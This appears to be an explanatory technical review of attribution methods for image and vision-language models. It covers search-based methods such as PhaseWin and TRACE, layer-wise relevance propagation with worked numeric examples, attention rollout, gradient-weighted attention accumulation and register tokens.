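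EAGLE also measures whether a word depends on the picture or on language habits. For each word, it adds up how far the probability lies above its minimum as the regions return one by one. The minimum leaves out the probability for the empty picture. For the bus, the probability of "red" is 0.1 with the empty picture and 0.9 from the first region onwards. The score is therefore zero, and the word appears to come from language habits alone, even though the picture raised its probability.

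### PhaseWin: fewer model runs

PhaseWin reduces the number of model runs by not testing every remaining region at every step. Each phase begins by testing all remaining regions once and accepting the one with the largest gain. PhaseWin then compares the other regions' gains with this one, discards the weakest regions, saves those in between for the next phase, and puts the strongest in a pool. Within the pool, it retests only a small window of candidates, 16 for an image of about 50 regions, and it ends the phase when the gains become too small. If the evidence forms a fixed number of groups, the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of regions, n, rather than n².

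Gu and colleagues compared the methods on 5,000 ImageNet pictures that CLIP ViT-L/14 classified correctly.

| Method | Model runs | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | μ-fidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain gradient | not counted | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.188 |
| RISE | 5,000 | 0.636 | 0.316 | 0.151 |
| greedy search | 1,736 | 0.824 | 0.139 | 0.174 |
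| PhaseWin | 872 | 0.799 | 0.163 | 0.172 |

PhaseWin comes close to greedy search with half the runs. Most of the remaining gap comes from about 13% of the images, in which a region's early gain is a poor predictor of its later gain. The largest saving in the paper, 29-fold on an object detector, compares PhaseWin on 50 regions with greedy search on 100. When both use 100 regions, the saving in the same test is 6.7-fold.

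### Searching for a high test score

The insertion test measures the sufficiency of the sets formed by taking regions in order, and the deletion test measures their necessity. EAGLE tries to maximise the sum of sufficiency and necessity over these sets, which is almost the same quantity that the tests measure. A high score is therefore partly a sign that the optimisation worked. Chen and colleagues' own comparison on captions by Qwen2.5-VL 7B shows this connection.

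| Score used in the search | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| sufficiency only | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| necessity only | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| both | 0.701 | 0.460 |

Searching for a sufficient set of regions improves the insertion score, and searching for a necessary set improves the deletion score. The PhaseWin comparison also reports μ-fidelity, which the search does not optimise. μ-fidelity is the correlation between the summed scores of random groups of regions and the drop in output when those groups are removed. On this measure, greedy search scores below the plain gradient. This isn't conclusive, because the values are all close together and scores from a method built to rank regions need not add up. But greedy search's large lead on insertion and deletion should not count as evidence that it is more faithful in general.

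A search is also more likely to pick a region that scores highly only because of how the image was masked. *RISE* warns that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background may look like a balloon to a classifier. One such case has little effect on an average over thousands of masks, but a search for the highest probability of "balloon" would select it.

### TRACE: searching for a set of fixed size

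Greedy search never reconsiders its early choices, so it can miss regions that are only useful together. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, propose two ways around this. CoPAIR merges 64 regions into about 16 larger groups, tests the groups singly and in pairs, and uses the best result as the starting point for greedy search or PhaseWin. TRACE searches directly for a set of exactly k of the original regions:

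1. Give all regions the same weight.
2. Draw 32 sets of k regions, favouring regions with high weights.
3. Run the model on each set with the rest of the picture hidden, and record the sufficiency.
4. Keep the seven best sets.
5. Raise the weights of regions that occur often in these seven sets and lower the others.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been five rounds, then return the best set seen in any round.

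This takes about 160 runs, although there are 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 regions from 64. In step 5, let q be the fraction of the seven best sets that contain a region. TRACE first mixes in a little of the average frequency,

q′ = 0.95q + 0.05k/n

and then updates the region's weight θ to

0.3θ + 0.7 log(q′/(1 − q′))

With k = 8, a region that occurs in five of the seven sets in the first round becomes about 60 times as likely to be drawn first as one that occurs in none. This is a harsh penalty for absent regions, because about 39% of the regions would be missing from all seven sets by chance even if all sets scored the same.

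The result also depends on k. Gu and colleagues ran TRACE with k = 8 and k = 10 on 100 pictures and compared the set of eight with the top eight of the ten. On average, the two sets shared only 46% of their regions. Several different sets may be equally good, or 160 runs may be too few to find the best one. We can't tell which explanation is right from the overlap alone.

On ImageNet, starting greedy search from TRACE's set raised the insertion area for correctly classified images from 0.843 to 0.868 with CLIP ViT-L/14, from 0.668 to 0.685 with CLIP RN101, and from 0.841 to 0.848 with ResNet-101. CoPAIR scored higher on CLIP RN101, at 0.704. Random starting sets did not help in a smaller test on CLIP ViT-L/14, so the gain there comes from TRACE's search. However, the deletion area got worse on both ResNets, rising from 0.046 to 0.072 and from 0.130 to 0.142, probably because TRACE selects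 regions only for sufficiency.

For vision-language models, Gu and colleagues used the yes/no questions of POPE and *RePOPE* (2025), which corrects errors in POPE's answers. On POPE, the target was the model's own answer. On RePOPE, they used questions the model had answered wrongly, with the correct answer as the target. The table gives the insertion areas.

| Model and questions | LLaVA-CAM (gradient map) | Greedy search | TRACE, then greedy search |
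|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, POPE | 0.7652 | 0.9305 | 0.9353 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, POPE | 0.7563 | 0.9152 | 0.9165 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, RePOPE | 0.3745 | 0.8055 | 0.8045 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, RePOPE | 0.3697 | 0.7683 | 0.7859 |

The gain over greedy search is small, and in one case there is none. TRACE is more useful when the user wants only a small set, because it then needs about 160 runs instead of more than 4,000.

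### What it means to repair a hallucinated answer

Gu and colleagues also report that TRACE "repairs" 94.44% of Qwen's wrong answers on RePOPE (255 of 270) and 96.00% of LLaVA's (288 of 300). The procedure starts with a question the model answered wrongly, such as saying "yes" when asked whether there is a cup in the picture. TRACE searches for the ten regions that, when shown alone, give the correct answer, "no", the highest probability. It then hides the other regions, about 54 of them, and asks the question again. The case counts as repaired if the model now answers correctly.

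A repair does not change the model, which would make the same mistake on the original picture. The method also needs the correct answer in advance, so it cannot detect or prevent hallucinations in use. A repair shows that some small part of the picture leads the model to the right answer. When the model missed an object, this suggests that it can recognise the object once other things are hidden. A repair is much weaker evidence when the model invented an object, because hiding most of a picture is an easy way to get a "no". The reported rates combine both kinds of error.

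The repair results do not include random masks, so it is unclear how much the guided search contributes. TRACE tests about 160 sets and keeps the one most favourable to the correct answer. If only 2% of random sets led to the correct answer in each picture, 160 independent draws would find at least one 96% of the time. Greedy search repaired more than 99% of cases on both models, but it had a further advantage because a case counted as repaired if any set along its order worked. The gradient map LLaVA-CAM had the same advantage and repaired only 70% and 68%, so the choice of regions matters.

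Chen and colleagues use a stricter form of repair that removes as few regions as possible. InternVL3.5 missed a spoon that was partly behind a fork, but answered correctly once they hid the head of the fork. The diagnosis is convincing because most of the picture remained visible. But the model was still answering a question about an edited picture. In another example, Qwen2.5-VL missed a truck at first and found it after the masking, but described it as partly obscured by "a large black shape that appears to be edited into the photo".

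## Layer-wise relevance propagation: sharing out the output score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a propagation method, so it needs only one run of the model to explain a picture, while search methods need hundreds or thousands. Bach, Binder and colleagues proposed it for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), two years before the transformer appeared. LRP starts with the output score, usually the logit of one class, and treats it as the relevance of the output neuron. Each neuron then passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to how much they contributed to its value.

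Suppose neuron j adds up its inputs aᵢ with weights wᵢⱼ and a constant bⱼ, the bias:

zⱼ = Σ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ

The basic rule gives input i the relevance

Rᵢ = Σ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

where the sum runs over all the neurons j that i feeds. If there are no biases, the shares of each neuron add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer and equals the output. This is conservation.

### A two-layer network by hand

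Take the inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 and the network

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 1

y = 2h₁ + h₂ = 7

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Of the output of 7, h₁ contributed 6 and h₂ contributed 1, so these are their relevances. Each then divides its relevance between the two inputs.

| | To x₁ | To x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| from h₁ | 4 | 2 | 6 |
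| from h₂ | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The −1 is correct in that x₂ lowers h₂. The final scores are 6 and 1, and they add up to the output.

### The epsilon, gamma and identity rules

The basic rule breaks down when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. If the contributions are 1.01 and −1.00, the neuron's value is 0.01, and the shares are 101 and −100 times its relevance. Bach and colleagues therefore add a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ:

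Rᵢ = Σ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ ± ε) × Rⱼ

This epsilon rule prevents division by zero but loses some relevance at each step. With ε = 1 in the first layer of the example, the inputs get 4 and 1, which add up to 5 instead of 7. h₁ loses a quarter of its relevance and h₂ loses half, because the rule removes a larger share of relevance from neurons with smaller values.

The gamma rule favours positive contributions instead. It replaces each weight w by w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is w if the weight is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 1, positive weights double and negative ones stay the same. In the example, h₁ still gives 4 and 2, because both of its weights double. For h₂, the contributions become 4 and −1, so its relevance of 1 splits into 1.33 and −0.33. The inputs now get 5.33 and 1.67, which again add up to 7. As γ grows, the scores approach 5 and 2, because the negative share of h₂'s relevance shrinks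 towards zero.

This version of the gamma rule assumes that a layer's inputs are not negative, which is true after a ReLU but not for the token vectors of a transformer. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) gives a general form, which strengthens the contributions with the same sign as the neuron's total.

The identity rule covers functions with one input and one output, such as ReLU. The output depends only on that input, so the input gets all the relevance. Softmax, layer normalisation and products of two activations need their own rules.

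### When LRP equals gradient times input

The gradient of the output is the list of its slopes, one for each input. While both hidden units are active, the example network computes

y = 2(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂

so its gradient is (3, 1). Multiplying each slope by its input gives 6 and 1, the same scores as LRP with ε near zero.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the epsilon rule is ordinary backpropagation with the slope of each nonlinearity replaced by the ratio of its output to its input. For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are equal, since both are 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) states the equivalence for all piecewise linear activations with the biases included, but strictly it holds only if every piece lies on a line through the origin. For example, a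 ReLU capped at 6 has a slope of 0 above the cap, but its ratio stays positive.

LRP and gradient times input also differ for smooth activations. The Vision Transformer uses GELU, a rounded version of ReLU. At an input of −1, GELU outputs −0.159, so the ratio of output to input is 0.159, but the slope is −0.083. The two methods therefore pass back scores of opposite sign through this neuron. They also differ when ε is large or γ is above zero, even with ReLU.

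Where they agree, they share the weakness that an input of zero always scores zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes this as an implicit zero reference. Whether a black patch can get any relevance may therefore depend on whether the software encodes black as 0 or as another number.

### Why gradients are noisy and what gamma changes

A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and its gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Deep networks have so many of these jumps that two nearly identical pictures can have very different gradients. Researchers call this gradient shattering. It already occurs in the example network near the point where h₂ switches off.

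| Input | Output | Scores, ε near zero | Scores, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1.00) | 4.03 | 3.03 and 1.00 | 2.04 and 1.99 |
| (1.00, 1.01) | 4.02 | 2.00 and 2.02 | 2.00 and 2.02 |

The output hardly changes between the two rows, but under the basic rule the first score falls by a third and the second doubles. h₂ causes this change. Its value in the first row is only 0.01, but it adds 1.01 to one score and subtracts 1.00 from the other. The gamma rule doubles the positive contribution, which makes the denominator larger, so h₂ adds only 0.02 and subtracts 0.01.

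The epsilon rule reduces the same noise by softening ReLU's on-off switch in the backward pass, as *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows. With ε = 0.1, a neuron with a value of 3 passes back 97% of its relevance, while one with a value of 0.01 passes back only 9%. The gamma rule loses no relevance, but it understates evidence against the prediction.

Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, recommend the epsilon rule for the upper layers of a convolutional network and the gamma rule, or a similar one, for the convolutional layers below. They recommend this because the positive or negative effect of a single pixel is hard to identify, so it is better to score pixels in groups. For transformers, Achtibat and colleagues found the noise pronounced in vision models and not visible in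 language models. They use the gamma rule only in the linear layers of vision transformers and the epsilon rule elsewhere.

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for treating positive and negative contributions separately. It derives limits on how large the scores can get, though these don't guarantee that the scores are correct. The limits depend on the size of the weights for gradients and the epsilon rule, but not for LRP-β, which divides positive and negative contributions by separate totals.

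The 2026 supplement to the same paper adds deletion tests on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with three networks, in which maps became less faithful when γ was too low. Its example for the transformer SwinV2-T treats a γ of 10 as too low and 1,000 as appropriate. In the worked example, x₂ would lose 0.0005 through h₂ at γ = 1,000 instead of 1, so a map that does well on deletion tests may contain almost no negative evidence.

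### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that partly agreed with LIME, deal with the jumps by averaging along the line from a baseline x′ to the real input x:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). The difference from gradient times input shows in the toy model of the bus, which a few ReLU units can reproduce:

r = ReLU(A + B) − ReLU(A + B − 1)

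output = 0.1 + 0.8 × ReLU(r + word − 1)

With everything present, a small change in either patch has no effect, so gradient times input gives the same scores as leave-one-out. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a line from a baseline to the full input, gives exactly the Shapley values when the baseline is empty: 0.133 for each patch and 0.533 for the word. Another network with the same eight outputs could give different scores, because the line passes through half-present patches that the table doesn't define. The method needs a backward pass for every point on the line, whereas LRP needs only one. It also needs a baseline, and Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, object that there is no criterion for choosing one without known correct attributions. Achtibat and colleagues report that averaging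 did not remove the noise in large transformers.

### Deep Taylor Decomposition and the reference point

LRP seems to need no baseline, but each of its rules implies one. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, start from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value and slopes at a reference point x̃:

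f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃)

If f(x̃) is zero, the terms of the sum can serve as relevances. A good reference point for a photograph of a building is the same photograph with only the building blurred. Such points are hard to find for a whole network. Bach and colleagues warn that a search near the original may find a picture that people can't distinguish from it, and such a picture explains nothing.

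Deep Taylor Decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time, approximating the neuron's relevance as its activation times a constant. An active ReLU neuron is linear, so a reference point is easy to find and the expansion adds no error beyond that of the approximation. The next table shows the expansion for h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which has a relevance of 1 in the worked example.

| Rule | Reference point | To x₁ | To x₂ |
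|---|---|---|---|
| ε near zero | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| ε = 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1 | −0.5 |
| γ = 1 | (0.67, 0.67) | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| very large γ | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| squared weights | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and uses the reference point nearest to the input. h₂ is zero at every reference point except (1, 0.5), where it is 0.5, and ε absorbs this 0.5. The basic rule's reference point is the farthest from the input, and Samek and colleagues think this is why the rule brings irrelevant factors into the map.

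Although x₂ lowers h₂, its score in the table ranges from −1 to 0.5 depending on the rule. Deep Taylor Decomposition can be used to identify what each rule assumes, but not which assumption is right. When γ = 1, the reference point is (0.67, 0.67) for h₂ but (0, 0) for h₁, so no single input is the baseline for the whole map, whereas with leave-one-out a reader can at least see the grey square used as the baseline.

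The constant is also an approximation, because the relevance arriving from above depends on the activations below. Samek and colleagues argue that this dependence is weak because it passes through two nested sums. Their argument is plausible but does not bound the error.

### What happens to the biases

A bias contributes to a neuron's value without coming from any input. Suppose h₂ in the worked example is ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) = 2, so the output is 8. Three common ways to treat the bias give different maps.

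| Treatment of the bias | x₁ | x₂ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| it keeps its share | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| the inputs split its share equally | 6.5 | 1.5 | |
| the denominator leaves it out | 8 | 0 | |

Achtibat and colleagues choose the first treatment and count the bias as an extra neuron, so the total is still 8 but the inputs get only 7. Arras and colleagues note that the input scores add up to the logit only if all biases are zero, and suggest setting them to zero to check the software. The other two treatments make the input scores add up to 8 by assigning the inputs the remaining 1, which no input caused.

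### What conservation does and does not guarantee

Conservation puts the scores on the same scale as the output, so they can be read as shares of it. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, use these shares to measure how much a translation model relies on the source sentence and how much on the words it has already generated. But the shares depend on the propagation rule. In the worked example, x₁ gets 86% of the output with ε near zero, 76% with γ = 1 and 71% with a very large γ. Voita and colleagues chose to count only positive contributions on grounds of plausibility, because the heatmaps with negative ones did not look reasonable.

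Many useless maps also conserve relevance. Montavon and colleagues give two examples: one spreads the output evenly over all pixels, and the other assigns all of it to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues describe a rule that shares out the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For x₁ − x₂ with inputs 2 and 1, it would give x₂ a third of the output as positive evidence, although x₂ lowers the result. Conservation also holds in a network with random weights, so some tests randomise the weights to see whether the map changes.

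Standard LRP rules can make such errors too. Sarpong and Commey point out that an input the model ignores can still get relevance under some of them. A small network shows how:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂)

For inputs that are not negative, this equals x₁. With inputs 2 and 1, the output is 2, and the basic rule correctly gives scores of 2 and 0. With γ = 1 in both layers, the scores are 1.6 and 0.4. They still add up to 2, but a fifth of the credit goes to x₂, which has no effect on the output. If the network computed x₁ directly, the same rule would give x₂ nothing, so the error comes from how the network is built rather than from the function it computes.

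## Accumulating attention across layers in image-text models

LRP needs a rule for every operation in the network. A simpler approach follows only the attention weights, which a transformer already computes and which seem to show what each token uses. In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether these weights explain a prediction at all.

### The dispute over attention weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested text models with a single attention layer on top of a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. They argued that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the predictions.

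Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, attention had a correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup messages, neither correlation was above 0.14. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed much better with each other. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, attention's correlation with gradients on IMDB rose to about 0.65. This suggests that the main problem is the LSTM's mixing of information between words. The LSTM's output vector at the position of "waste" also contains information from the surrounding words, so a high weight there is not necessarily a high weight on "waste".

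For the other test, they changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original attention was mostly on "waste" and the alternative was mostly on "was", yet the output was 0.01 both times. Diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes was an exception, where a few words are decisive and changing the weights did change the positive predictions.

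Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but dispute the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched separately for each text, and no trained model had produced the weights they found. An average IMDB review has 179 weights and only one output, so it isn't surprising that many combinations of weights give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

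They ran four tests of their own:

- They replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On one news dataset, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Such a dataset can't settle the dispute, because the model hardly needs attention. On the diabetes data, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They retrained the model with different random seeds. For patients without diabetes, the seed alone changed the weights considerably, which makes the alternative weights there less remarkable.
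- They trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention. On IMDB, its predictions differed by only 0.014 on average, while its attention differed by 0.41 on a scale that ends at 0.69.
- They used attention weights to guide a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On IMDB, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an imitating model.

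Learned attention therefore contains information about which words matter. The imitating models are weaker evidence against attention than they seem, because a different model may work differently, and its attention could correctly reflect that difference. The low correlation with leave-one-out is stronger evidence against attention, and neither side disputes it. All of these experiments used a single attention layer, whereas a transformer mixes its tokens again in every layer.

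### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, try to undo the mixing by tracing attention back to the input. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads of each layer into one matrix W. It then adds the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, which carries each token's old content forward:

Â = 0.5W + 0.5I

The rollout is the product of these matrices, Â_L ⋯ Â₂Â₁, with the last layer on the left. Suppose there are two layers, and in each the classification token attends equally to itself and to one patch, while the patch attends only to itself. After the identity is added, the classification token keeps 0.75 of its content in each layer and takes 0.25 from the patch. The patch's share after two layers is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.44.

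Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They compared its attention with leave-one-out scores, which they computed by replacing each word in turn with an unknown-word token. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these scores and rollout had 0.71. In the first layer, where the tokens are still unmixed, raw attention had 0.69. Rollout's gain over raw attention nearly disappeared on a version of DistilBERT trained to judge sentiment, where the last-layer correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They also warn that rollout favours early tokens in models that generate text, because later tokens can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse.

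Sarpong and Commey still list rollout as a standard method for transformers. But *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout's map is the same whichever class scores highest. The formula doesn't use the model's output, so "bus" and "tree" get identical heatmaps. Rollout also can't show evidence against a class, because attention weights and their products are never negative, so a patch that lowers the probability of "bus" can be as bright as one that raises it.

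Rollout also ignores what the tokens contribute once the model attends to them. *LIG* (2026) notes that rollout leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks.

### Weighting attention by its gradient

Chefer and colleagues make the map depend on the target output y by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, ∂y/∂A. For one head, token i receives Oᵢ = Σ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, so

∂y/∂Aᵢⱼ = (∂y/∂Oᵢ) · vⱼ

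This brings in the value vector vⱼ, which rollout ignores, and everything the later layers do with it. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model, choose a target output, and compute the gradient for every attention weight.
2. Multiply each weight by its gradient and set negative products to zero.
3. Average over the heads to get one matrix per layer, Ā = mean of (∂y/∂A × A)⁺, with the multiplication done entry by entry.
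4. Start with R = I, since each token initially contains only itself.
5. Go through the layers from first to last and update R = R + Ā·R.
6. Read the scores from the classification token's row of R.

Take two tokens, the classification token and one patch, in that order. Suppose the weighted attention matrices of two layers are

A1 = [[0, 0.5], [0, 0]]

A2 = [[0.2, 0.1], [0, 0]]

After the first layer,

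R = I + A1 = [[1, 0.5], [0, 1]]

For the second layer, A2·R = [[0.2, 0.2], [0, 0]], so

R = [[1.2, 0.7], [0, 1]]

The patch's score of 0.7 is the sum of three contributions. Attention in layer 1 contributes 0.5, which the residual connection carries forward, and attention in layer 2 contributes 0.1. The other 0.1 is 0.2 × 0.5, for content that reached the classification token in layer 1 and was passed on by the token's attention to itself in layer 2.

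Each update needs to keep the old R, because otherwise only routes that use attention in every layer would count, and the patch would score 0.1. When Chefer and colleagues removed the old R from the updates for the model LXMERT, the map no longer ranked image regions usefully, and accuracy fell equally fast whether they deleted the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring regions first.

Unlike LRP scores, these scores don't add up to the output, and they depend on its scale. Doubling the target logit doubles every gradient. The patch's score more than doubles, from 0.7 to 1.6, because the contribution through both layers quadruples. Another patch that gets 0.75 from layer 2 alone would rise only to 1.5 and fall from first place to second, although the model ranks its outputs in the same order.

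### The rules for co-attention

VisualBERT has only self-attention, so a single matrix R is enough. For LXMERT, which also has co-attention, Chefer and colleagues keep four relevance maps, where t stands for text and i for image:

| Map | What it records | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Rᵗᵗ | relevance of words to words | identity |
| Rⁱⁱ | relevance of regions to regions | identity |
| Rᵗⁱ | relevance of regions to words | zero |
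| Rⁱᵗ | relevance of words to regions | zero |

The cross-modal maps start at zero because neither modality contains anything from the other yet. Let s be the modality whose tokens a layer updates and q the other one. Self-attention within s mixes its tokens along with anything they have already taken from q, so it updates two maps:

Rˢˢ = Rˢˢ + Ā·Rˢˢ

Rˢ𐞥 = Rˢ𐞥 + Ā·Rˢ𐞥

Co-attention also updates two maps:

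Rˢ𐞥 = Rˢ𐞥 + (R̄ˢˢ)ᵀ·Ā·R̄𐞥𐞥

Rˢˢ = Rˢˢ + Ā·R𐞥ˢ

The last rule is needed because the tokens of q may already contain content from s, which now returns to s.

R̄ is a normalised version of R. Gradients make the accumulated attention small compared with the identity matrix, so each token's relevance to itself would dominate without normalisation. The normalisation subtracts the identity, divides each row by its sum and adds the identity back. In the worked example, subtracting the identity leaves a first row of 0.2 and 0.7. Dividing by 0.9 gives 0.22 and 0.78, and adding the identity gives 1.22 and 0.78. The second row is all zeros after the subtraction, so it can't be divided by its sum, and adding the identity returns it to 0 and 1.

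Now suppose these two tokens are the classification token and a word, and the classification token has a weighted attention of 0.3 to one image region. The region's relevance is then 1.22 × 0.3 = 0.37 for the classification token and 0.78 × 0.3 = 0.23 for the word. The region is relevant to the word, even though the word didn't attend to it, because the classification token did and already contained some of the word's content.

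In LXMERT, the classification token is the first text token, so the first row of Rᵗᵗ gives the scores of the words and the first row of Rᵗⁱ gives those of the image regions.

### The evidence from 2021

The table gives the areas under the accuracy curve from Chefer and colleagues' deletion tests with LXMERT on 10,000 questions about images. Their earlier method uses LRP relevance instead of the attention weights in step 2.

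| Method | Image, lowest first (higher is better) | Image, highest first (lower is better) | Text, lowest first (higher is better) | Text, highest first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 58.64 | 57.23 | 32.05 | 39.29 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 61.34 | 54.17 | 38.32 | 32.56 |
| Earlier method with LRP | 61.46 | 52.75 | 48.24 | 21.68 |
| Gradient-weighted accumulation | 63.24 | 51.10 | 48.70 | 21.61 |

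Deleting the words that rollout ranked highest did less harm than deleting those it ranked lowest, so its ranking of the words is misleading here. The new method did slightly better than the earlier one for images and negligibly better for text. On VisualBERT, the two also performed similarly, although the new method did clearly better in some text tests.

The largest gain was on DETR, an object detector with an encoder and a decoder. DETR had learned to draw boxes around objects but not to trace their outlines. Chefer and colleagues turned the heatmap for each object detected in 5,000 photographs into a mask and compared the mask with outlines drawn by people. The average precision was 13.1 for the new method, 7.2 for the earlier one, 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. They lowered the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.2 and left out small objects, because otherwise the competing methods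 scored barely above chance. The comparison is also evidence only of plausibility.

On a plain Vision Transformer, the new method differs from the earlier one only in leaving out LRP. For the correct class, its area was slightly better when the lowest-scoring patches were removed first (55.67 against 55.04) and slightly worse when the highest-scoring patches were removed first (16.72 against 16.04). Chefer and colleagues concluded that LRP was unnecessary. Their new method only has to read out the attention modules, while LRP requires rewriting every layer. This is a good practical argument, but it applies only to using LRP to weight attention. Achtibat and colleagues later returned to LRP with rules for each operation in a transformer, and others extended gradient-weighted accumulation to models that write text, as *GRAF-VLA* (2026) describes.

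### What accumulated attention leaves out

Step 2 removes all negative evidence. Suppose a patch has products of 0.4 and −0.4 in two heads. The effects cancel, but the patch scores 0.2 because only the positive one counts. If both products are −0.4, it scores 0, the same as a patch with no effect on the answer. In the map for "red", a patch of green paint that counts against the answer could therefore look the same as an irrelevant patch of sky.

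The update also has no term for the feed-forward networks. They still have some influence through the gradient, which passes through all later parts of the model, including the final classifier, as *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) points out. But a gradient only describes the effect of small changes, and *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026), a critique of Chefer's method, identifies this linear approximation as a fundamental source of error. The update also does some double counting, because the gradient for an attention weight in layer 1 already reflects what layer 2 does with the result, and the update then multiplies by layer 2's weighted attention.

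The same critique notes that the method weights attention by its gradient but not the residual connection, which always counts as 1. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, argue that this scatters the relevance over disconnected areas. They replace the update with

R = αR + βĀ·R

where α + β = 1 and each row of Ā sums to 1. They set α by comparing gradient times value for the tokens before and after the attention step. Huang and colleagues report better results in deletion tests on image questions and captions. However, α is a single number per layer, so it can't reflect that attention may change one token completely and leave another almost as it was.

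Averaging the heads can also add noise. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (Song, Cui et al., 2024) keeps only heads that follow grammatical relations or attend to a fixed relative position, such as the previous word. This improved explanations of text models in deletion tests. But grammatical relations have no obvious counterpart among image patches, so this way of selecting heads doesn't carry over directly to vision models.

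Accumulated attention can also produce a checkerboard of bright and dark squares. The 196 patches of a 224 × 224 image get a 14 × 14 grid of scores, and nothing makes neighbouring scores similar. When the grid is enlarged to the size of the photograph, each score becomes a visible block. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) traced similar blocks in Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's features by their gradients, to a 7 × 7 grid enlarged 32 times. The block edges matched the grid rather than the object. Enlargement explains the squares, but not why one is bright and the next is dark.

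### Register tokens

Some isolated bright patches have a different cause. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that vision transformers use some patches, usually uniform background whose own content the model doesn't need, to store information about the whole image. These patches show up as bright spots in attention maps and often have unusually long vectors. The paper proposes training the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image and can store this information instead.

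Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the experiments. They defined outliers as the 2% of tokens with the longest vectors and trained linear models to extract information from single tokens. The table gives the results for DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer trained without labels.

| Task for the linear model | Normal tokens | Outlier tokens |
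|---|---|---|
| Identify the patch's position | 45.5% | 7.6% |
| Reconstruct the patch's pixels (error) | 337 | 926 |
| Classify the whole image | 50.0% | 68.3% |

The outlier tokens contain less information about their own patch and more about the whole image. When a map highlights a patch of sky, the model may therefore have used that token without using the sky itself. Baxevanakis and colleagues found outliers in small models too, and the pattern varied with the architecture. In DINOv2-L, some patches attracted a lot of attention without having long vectors, so removing the tokens that do have them would not fix every map.

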